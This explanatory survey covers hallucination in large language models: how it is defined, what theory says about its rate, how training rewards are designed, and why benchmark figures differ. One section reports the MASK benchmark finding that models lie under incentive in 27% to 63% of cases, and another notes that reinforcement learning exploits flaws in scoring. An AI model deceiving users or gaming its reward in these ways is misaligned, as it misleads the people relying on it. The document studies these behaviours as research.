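# Hallucination in large language models: estimating how often it occurs and designing rewards that suppress it

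## What is a hallucination, and what must be known to train it away?

A large language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, picking each word according to probabilities it learned from a very large amount of text. Sometimes it produces a hallucination, which is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or has no support in the source the user told the model to use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025, they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the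 chatbots asked for more context or abstained (declined to answer, for example by saying "I don't know").

A developer who wants to train hallucination out of a model needs to know which answers are hallucinated and how much to reward each kind of answer the model could give instead. Both depend on what counts as a hallucination, and researchers disagree about that.

### What counts as a hallucination

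Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, trace the term to a 2017 project on turning data into text, from which it passed to automatic summarisation. In those tasks the program worked from a source, and a hallucination was anything in the output that the source did not support. Chatbots often answer without a source, so researchers extended the term to cover false claims about the world, though not all in the same way. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three thought hallucination should be distinguished from openly expressed uncertainty, but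 only four had made that distinction in their own work.

The PGGB answers are closed-book, meaning the model relies on what it learned in training. A grounded answer must instead follow a text that the user supplies or a search retrieves. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". This answer is true, but it is still a hallucination because it contradicts the document. A grounded answer can be checked by comparing it with its source text, while a closed-book answer has to be checked against facts about the world.

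A reasoning error is a different kind of mistake. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 model, answering 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123. The correct product is 152,643. Some researchers count such errors as hallucinations. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) lists logical fallacies as a type of hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues use the word for miscounting the letters in a word, which they attribute to models processing text in chunks called tokens rather than in letters. This usage fits the definition, since a wrong product stated flatly is a false statement presented as fact. Treating reasoning errors separately is still useful, because the question contains everything needed to catch them.

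Some errors repeat falsehoods in the training data. GPT-3 answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, which is a common misconception. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high probability in the training text. Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination, since they exclude any statement that some part of the training data supports. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) does count such errors, and gives the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as an example. The second view makes more sense for a user, because a falsehood does the same damage whatever its source. But under that view, the developer can no longer treat agreement with the training data as evidence that an answer is sound.

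A lie differs from all of these because it contradicts what the model "believes". Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement S that differs from the speaker's belief B, with the intent that the receiver take S as true. To find B, they ask the model about a fact several times in neutral terms and check that the answers agree. To find S, they ask again in a situation that creates an incentive to say something false. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model has lied if it gives that figure when asked neutrally but a different one in a press statement. If it gives the same wrong figure both times, it is inaccurate but honest. Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of test cases. A lie and a hallucination can have identical wording, but more knowledge would prevent only the hallucination.

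### Where the boundary is disputed

People who know all the facts can still disagree about whether a vague claim is a hallucination. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) collects such cases, including whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close". In another, a basketball report credited a team's "frontcourt" with most of the damage, and readers disagreed about whether this was a hallucination because some took the word to mean three players and others two. Reiter would also count true statements that mislead. One report named a team's leading scorer and then said that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 pts", which he did, but for the opposing team. Kalai and colleagues cite Kees van Deemter's 2024 article on the definitional problem, *The pitfalls of defining hallucination*, when they discuss responses that contain several vague claims. Their own mathematics assumes that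 all possible responses have already been sorted into valid ones and errors, which is legitimate for a theorem, but a developer has to do the sorting.

Researchers disagree more sharply about outdated facts. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer. Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the model's training data. They classify it as a problem of "factuality", which they treat separately. Kim and colleagues treat missing current information as a standard cause of one type of hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

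*HAD* (2025), which presents a family of hallucination-detecting models, defines fabrication as unverifiable information not based on real-world knowledge. It exempts creative fiction, so a novelist's invented town is not an error. But a fictional claim is an error if the text presents it as fact. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. Whether a text presents a claim as fact depends on the request as much as on the sentence.

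The last disputed case is the hedged guess, and it bears most directly on training. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions whose grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", counts as incorrect because the grader ignores the hedge. Kim and colleagues would classify a low-confidence wrong answer as expressed uncertainty, and Norman and colleagues reserve the word hallucination for statements without qualifying language. The same reply is therefore an error under SimpleQA's rule but acceptable under theirs, and training on SimpleQA's rule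 does not reward a model for hedging.

### How training shapes a model's answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that it assigns high probability to real text. *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., OpenAI, 2025) explains that the training data consists of examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from patterns, so a pretrained model will produce a date that has the right form but may be wrong. The paper proves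 lower limits on how often pretrained models must make such errors.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, usually requests paired with good replies, and raises the probability of those replies. It turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions, and developers can include replies that say "I don't know". But the person writing the examples does not know which facts the model has learned. A correct reply that states an obscure fact the model never learned is, for that model, an example of asserting something without grounds. Bang and colleagues cite earlier work finding that adding new facts by fine-tuning can encourage hallucination.

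In reinforcement learning, the model generates one or more replies to each request, a scoring procedure gives each reply a reward r, and the training step raises the probability of replies that score above a baseline b and lowers the rest. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple and widely used method in which the push on each reply is proportional to r − b, where b is the average reward of the other replies to the same request. Suppose a model answers the PGGB question four times: once correctly (reward 1), once with "I don't know" (0), and twice with an invention (−1 each). The correct reply gets a push of +5/3, the abstention +1/3, and each invention −1. If inventions earned 0 instead of −1, the abstention would get −1/3, the same as an invention. Zhao and colleagues also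 note that this method directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only if the model produces it during training, so rare errors get little correction.

Left to itself, reinforcement learning will drive the model towards whatever scores well, including degenerate text that exploits flaws in the scoring. The usual safeguard is a KL anchor, a term that penalises the model for drifting from its starting version. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The model then maximises

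r′ = r − (1/β) × D_KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

and 1/β sets how tight the anchor is. The best attainable model under this rule takes the starting model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by e^(βr), and rescales. Take a question on which the starting model abstains 1% of the time and invents an answer 99% of the time, with rewards of 0 and −1. At 1/β = 0.2 the ideal trained model abstains 60% of the time. At 1/β = 2 it abstains 1.6% of the time and has hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues used both of these strengths, with rewards on a wider scale. A penalty for wrong answers therefore has no fixed strength of its own; its effect depends on the anchor and on how often the model abstained to begin with.

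A model could use calibrated confidence to decide when to abstain. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking models for a percentage and, separately, by asking each question 100 times and treating the share of identical answers as the confidence. The models of 2024 consistently overstated their confidence when they gave a percentage, though answers given with higher percentages were more often correct. Calibration does not require much knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has no knowledge of Māori and can say so, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

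### Estimating occurrence and estimating reward

Suppressing hallucination takes two estimates. The first is whether a given answer is hallucinated and how often that happens. Anything that labels answers in this way is a detector, whether it is a person, a second model or a web search. The hallucination rate calculated from these labels depends heavily on the denominator. On SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered wrongly on 36% of all questions and GPT-4o on 61%. Counting only the questions each model attempted, the rates based on figures from Wei and colleagues are 55.5% and 62%, so most of the gap disappears. Wrong answers made up 51% of the questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to answer correctly and 98% of those GPT-4o failed to answer correctly, because GPT-4o almost never abstained.

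The second estimate is how much reward a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention should each earn. There is little dispute about the order. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. But training also requires setting the gaps between the rewards, and the right gaps depend on the stakes. An invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. In Reiter's medical example, a consultation summary that wrongly reports the patient vomiting could lead to inappropriate care, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. By his argument, a system with more hallucinations overall may be better if fewer of them do damage.

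The reward depends on the detector. If the detector accepts "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as correct, training will reward the model for saying it, however carefully the developer chose the penalty for wrong answers.

Other unwanted behaviours, such as profanity, are easier to handle because they can be recognised from the text alone. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and counted a completion as bad if it contained any token from a hand-made list, mostly swear words. They could then calculate the exact probability of a bad completion by adding up the model's probabilities for every listed token in first place and in second place. Nobody can write such a list for hallucinations, because whether a sentence is a hallucination depends on facts in the world that someone has to look up. For example, the sentence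 "The most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo" was true in 2023 but false at the end of 2024.

Looking up the answers can also introduce errors. Wei and colleagues kept only questions for which two people had independently found the same answer, and still estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. The benchmark's questions were written to have a single indisputable answer, unlike most of what people ask a chatbot.

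The right reward for "I don't know" depends on whether the model could have answered the question. If it could, abstaining withholds knowledge; otherwise, abstaining is the best reply available. To test this, Kim and colleagues ask the question again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings, but no added hints. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. About ten paraphrases give fairly stable labels. The test is weaker for questions with only a few possible answers, because repeated guessing will eventually produce the right one. Adding paraphrases can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on the number of errors the model could have avoided only by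 abstaining.

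## Can theory predict how often a model will hallucinate?

Theory can set a lower limit on how often a pretrained model makes errors about certain kinds of facts, but it can't give the error rate of a finished chatbot. The main result comes from Kalai and colleagues, who released it as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They show that a pretrained model will generate errors wherever it can't distinguish valid text from invalid text, and that for some facts the training data provide no basis for doing so.

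### From generating answers to classifying them

Each text in a finite set of plausible texts is either valid, and belongs to V, or an error, and belongs to E. The training text comes from a distribution p that contains no errors. The pretrained model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

Any such model can also serve as a classifier that answers the question "is this text valid?" If the model gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the classifier accepts the text. Otherwise it rejects it. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on a mixture in which half the texts are valid ones drawn from p and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The share that it labels wrongly is errᵢᵢᵥ, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Their Theorem 1 holds for any language model:

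err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

|V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. δ measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts the classifier accepts, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. Each error that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ. If the valid texts that the classifier rejects have total probability q under p, they make up q/2 of the mixture. By the definition of δ, the model generates rejected texts with total probability at least q − δ. It generates each of them with probability at most 1/|E|,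 so the valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E| and the errors contribute at least q − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

For example, suppose a model has no information about a stranger's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below the threshold, so δ is 0 and the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore mislabels the valid half of the mixture, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ 1/2. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

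Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model generated the texts in T too often, lowering all their probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions of the training text, so training would tend to lower them. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss with respect to this factor, and the slope is zero once the loss reaches a minimum. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated to text that mostly gives answers, so its δ is large enough to cancel the rest of the bound.

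### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues call facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, arbitrary facts. A model can know only the ones in its training data, so its error rate depends on how many are missing. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but the Good–Turing estimate uses the facts that appear exactly once to infer the probability of encountering a new one, which statisticians call the missing mass. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. The estimated chance that the next sighting will be a new species is 20%. The reasoning is that if the birdwatcher crossed out one sighting at random, there would be a 20% chance that its species appeared nowhere else in the notebook.

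Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions and answers. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question c has, which is 364 for birthdays. The Kalai and colleagues proof uses the fact that training can't depend on answers missing from the data. One can therefore imagine drawing each missing birthday at random after training has finished. On those questions the classifier does no better than a coin toss, and twice its error rate comes to about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

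In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a pretrained model should err on at least 20% of birthday facts. Correction terms lower this minimum to 18% with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, and to less than 8% with one million examples, because the estimate is less certain. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses on the rest. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models in general.

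The memorising algorithm gets all the singletons right and errs only on people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text. The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If ten celebrities account for 800 of 1,000 birthday mentions and 200 other people get one mention each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 95% of the people are singletons. The predicted error rate assumes that people come up in questions as often as they do in the training text, so someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.

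Country capitals are at the other extreme. Nearly all of them appear many times, so the singleton rate is about zero and the formula sets no useful limit. In practice, models rarely get them wrong.

### Invented references and other failures of the model

Chatbots have often invented books and articles. The singleton rate doesn't explain this well, because a typical title appears on personal web pages, in CVs and in several indexes, since authors and publishers want their work to be noticed. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause could be poor models, which represent information badly even when the training data contain it. They point out that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same data.

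Theorem 1 covers this case too. Let G be the set of all classifiers that one type of model can produce with different parameters and thresholds, and let opt(G) be the lowest misclassification rate among them. Then errᵢᵢᵥ can't be lower than opt(G), however much data the developer collects. The paper's example is the trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it can't match "her mind" to the first prompt and "his mind" to the second. If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

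A better model avoids this kind of error without needing any new facts. In its preprint, OpenAI reports asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and getting answers of 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

The singleton bound extends an earlier result, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), to cover questions and abstention. Kalai and Vempala considered posts about who ate what for lunch, where and when. If half of such posts occur exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should produce false ones about half the time. Despite the paper's title, they write that this does not mean hallucination is inevitable, because training after pretraining can reduce it at the cost of calibration. GPT-4's confidence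 on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this tradeoff.

OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable. A program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk about the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce the rate to zero. Abstention already makes a large difference in real models. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions and answered 20.8% wrongly, while o4-mini abstained on 2.6% and answered 76.8% wrongly. The share of correct answers was slightly higher for o4-mini (20.6% against 16.0%).

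However, a model that gives up calibration can still hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, consider any model that sometimes produces statements absent from its training data. They assume there are at most K true statements, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true, where |U| is the number of unseen statements. Because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, almost everything new the model produces will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. This result does not apply to the database program because it never produces a new claim about an arbitrary fact.

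The assumption of equal likelihood suits birthdays but not chemistry, where known compounds make some unseen ones more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a group of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among the candidates a model proposes from this group, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per hallucination on average. Abstaining on all uncertain candidates would prevent both the hallucinations and the discoveries.

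The theory of computation provides a separate argument that hallucination is inevitable. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) imagine a numbered list of models and a numbered list of all possible questions. They define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. A similar construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions, whatever its design or training data. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because the formal world they define in the paper is part of the real one.

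The proof shows that for each model there is some set of correct answers that the model will get wrong, but not that the questions people ask have answers of this kind. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) adds that infinitely many errors can still be rare. A model that failed on every question longer than a million characters would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly any user would notice. The paper proves that with suitable algorithms and enough good training data, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as desired. For arbitrary facts, though, it may be impossible to collect enough data. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items seen only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

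Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that output. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, counts only wrong yes-or-no answers. A program that always abstains then never hallucinates, and the problem becomes how many questions a program can answer without hallucinating. But for a sufficiently rich theory of arithmetic, no program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. Imamura says that this result does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

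The dispute depends largely on whether a model may decline to answer. If it may, hallucination is avoidable, but the model may withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers, because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves a related result about formal languages, which are sets of valid strings. For some collections of languages, a generator can reach a certain breadth only if it hallucinates at a certain rate, and hallucinating more does not increase its breadth further.

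### Tests of the singleton prediction

Testing the prediction requires knowing how often each fact occurs in the training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) built their own data so they could control this frequency. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it, so a slope of one half is compatible with the theorem. However, they used the formula as a guide and did not strictly check the inequality.

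They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and again found less hallucination when fewer facts were singletons. To test the role of calibration, they disturbed it by repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. This made the T5-Small model overconfident about the repeated facts and cut its hallucination rate by about 40%. Late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, where hallucination fell by 8–10% only when the repetition came at the start of training.

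Kalai and colleagues cite this study as largely corroborating their theory. It supports the direction of the effect, but Miao and Kearns found that its size varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so no fixed multiplier converts a singleton rate into a hallucination rate. The journal lists the reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so this check on their theory was less independent than it might have been.

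Uzunoglu and colleagues provide evidence from larger models. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and varied the singleton share, which is the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. With a higher singleton share, both models recovered more materials that entered the database after the training data were collected. Hallucination also rose in gpt-oss-20b, measured using unseen materials from the same version of the database as the training data. When they trained for three or five passes instead of one, calibration worsened as the singleton share rose, and discoveries no longer increased. This fits the theory, in which miscalibration weakens the link.

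*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) provides weak evidence against the singleton prediction. It examined deployed models that match clinical text to codes in SNOMED CT, a medical terminology, and found that they hallucinated only very slightly more on rarer concepts (a correlation of −0.04). However, the study measured rarity by how often concepts occurred in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, which may be a poor guide to their frequency in the models' training data.

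### Why the theory gives no rate for a deployed model

An outsider would need the training data to calculate the bound for a commercial chatbot, and Das and Srivastava note that these data are rarely available. Even with the data, they would have to recognise when two differently worded sentences state the same fact, since otherwise a fact repeated in new words would be counted as two singletons. They also wouldn't know δ, because later training changes it. And users' questions don't follow the same distribution as the training text.

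The result would still be only a lower limit. Poor models and falsehoods in the training data can add errors, while web search can supply facts the model never learned.

The theorem gives an average over many facts, and its proof treats each missing answer as a random draw, so it also can't show whether a particular answer is wrong. In the birthday example, it implies that a pretrained model should get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones.

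## Why do published hallucination rates disagree so widely?

Published hallucination rates disagree partly because their denominators differ, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Dividing wrong answers by all questions measures how often a model answers wrongly, while dividing by attempted questions measures how often it is wrong when it does answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA figures for two later models show the difference. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%, so its error rate was 26% of all questions but 54% of those it attempted. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on only 1%, so its two rates were nearly the same, at 75% and 76%.

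| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| attempted questions | 54% (26/48) | 76% (75/99) |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% (26/78) | 99% (75/76) |

The share of all questions answered falsely is the chance that someone who asks a question of this kind gets a false answer, and it is almost three times as high for o4-mini as for GPT-5-thinking-mini. The share of attempted questions matters to someone who already has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it. Both models do poorly by that measure, since even GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong in more than half of the answers it gave. The share of questions not answered correctly measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right one, and o4-mini almost always gave a wrong answer. A scoreboard that reported only accuracy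 would put o4-mini slightly ahead.

The three rates also respond differently when a model improves, and one of them can rise sharply even when the model learns a great deal and makes no new errors. Suppose GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52 of every 100 questions, learned the answers to 42 of those 52 and still got the same 26 wrong. Its wrong answers would remain at 26% of all questions and fall to 29% of attempts. But they would rise from 33% to 72% of the questions not answered correctly, because most of the abstentions in that denominator would have become correct answers.

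Separate runs of the same benchmark also differ, though by less. In the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues report, GPT-5-mini gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to 25% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The figure was 33% in OpenAI's run, which apparently tested the same small model.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the number of questions not answered correctly as the denominator of its hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's benchmark of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

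An automated system built on GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards any that are ambiguous or depend on one particular text. For example, the draft question "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" makes sense only to someone looking at its source page. The system revised it to ask what type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the delete operator on super.prop. The system also tries the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set is hard for them.

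The model under test has no search or other tools. Its instructions are to give only the answer, and to say so if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

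The grading rules are more lenient than SimpleQA's toward some hedged guesses. Asked who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology, a model might reply that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The answer is Ginet, and the reply counts as not attempted. On SimpleQA, a reply was graded incorrect because it added that van Dijk may also have scored.

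If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three published measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A score of 0 means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. Only three of the 36 models in the original paper scored above 0, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point.

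Two results from the original paper show how misleading the hallucination rate can be on its own. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, had 81%. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 39%. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions it got wrong, which was 22% for Haiku and 49% for GPT-5. Leaving partial answers aside, the answers each model gave were about equally likely to be wrong (58% for Haiku and 56% for GPT-5), and Haiku had the lower hallucination rate because it answered far less often.

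In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models score lower on the new version because of this change, not because they have become worse. The change affects the three measures differently. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly and 1,200 wrongly, and abstains on 1,200. Its accuracy is 60%, its net score 40 and its hallucination rate 50%. If the company removes 1,000 questions that the model got right, its accuracy falls to 52% and its net score to 28. The hallucination rate stays at 50%, because correct answers don't appear in that formula. This is an advantage of the measure, since nobody can improve a model's rate by padding the test with easy questions.

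In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting had both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between them is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate works out at 12/21, or about 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

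The first leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, so it answered about 31% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was 48%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). In about a year, the leading model's wrong answers fell from 31% to 12% of all questions, even though the test had become harder. Yet the leading model's hallucination rate rose. Fable answers many more questions correctly than Opus did, so it fails less often, and wrong answers make up a larger share of its failures.

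Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rates, both about 4%, which means that each answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. Three settings of Fable 5.2 had the highest net scores, at 67, 65 and 64. Argon's accuracy can't have been above about 66%, because with its low hallucination rate it would then have scored above 64 and placed among them. Argon must therefore have abstained or given a partial answer on about a third of the questions or more, compared with about 9% for Fable. The choice between Argon and Fable depends on how many missing answers a user would accept to avoid one false answer.

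The next lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, which, judging by its name, has only about 1.7 billion parameters. A model can get a low rate with very little knowledge by abstaining. Suppose such a model answered 3% of the questions correctly and 8% wrongly, and refused the other 89%. Its hallucination rate would be 8/97, or about 8%, although nearly three-quarters of the answers it gave would be false.

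### Tests that count claims, summaries or conversations

Short questions leave out much of what people do with chatbots. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation began with one of 950 opening questions, and a separate model playing the user asked two follow-up questions. The model under test had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging system then looked for the source, read its full text where possible, and checked whether it existed and whether it supported the claim.

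The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose cited source does not exist or does not support them. For example, a model claimed that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination. Models rarely cite sources for code, so for programming Fan and colleagues instead counted a whole response as hallucinated if it contained even one non-existent package, function or installation command.

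Abstentions do not enter the HalluHard rate for claims at all. Nor does a high rate mean that most of the claims were false, because a true statement also fails if the model attaches it to a source that doesn't contain it. The figures (in %) for two models with and without web search were:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
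| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Depending on the row, these results can support the claim that search cuts hallucination by two-thirds, barely changes it or slightly increases it. Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate, but it raised that model's rate in programming and GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in law. The average also mixes shares of claims with shares of responses, so it has no simple meaning for a user and is best used to rank models on this one test.

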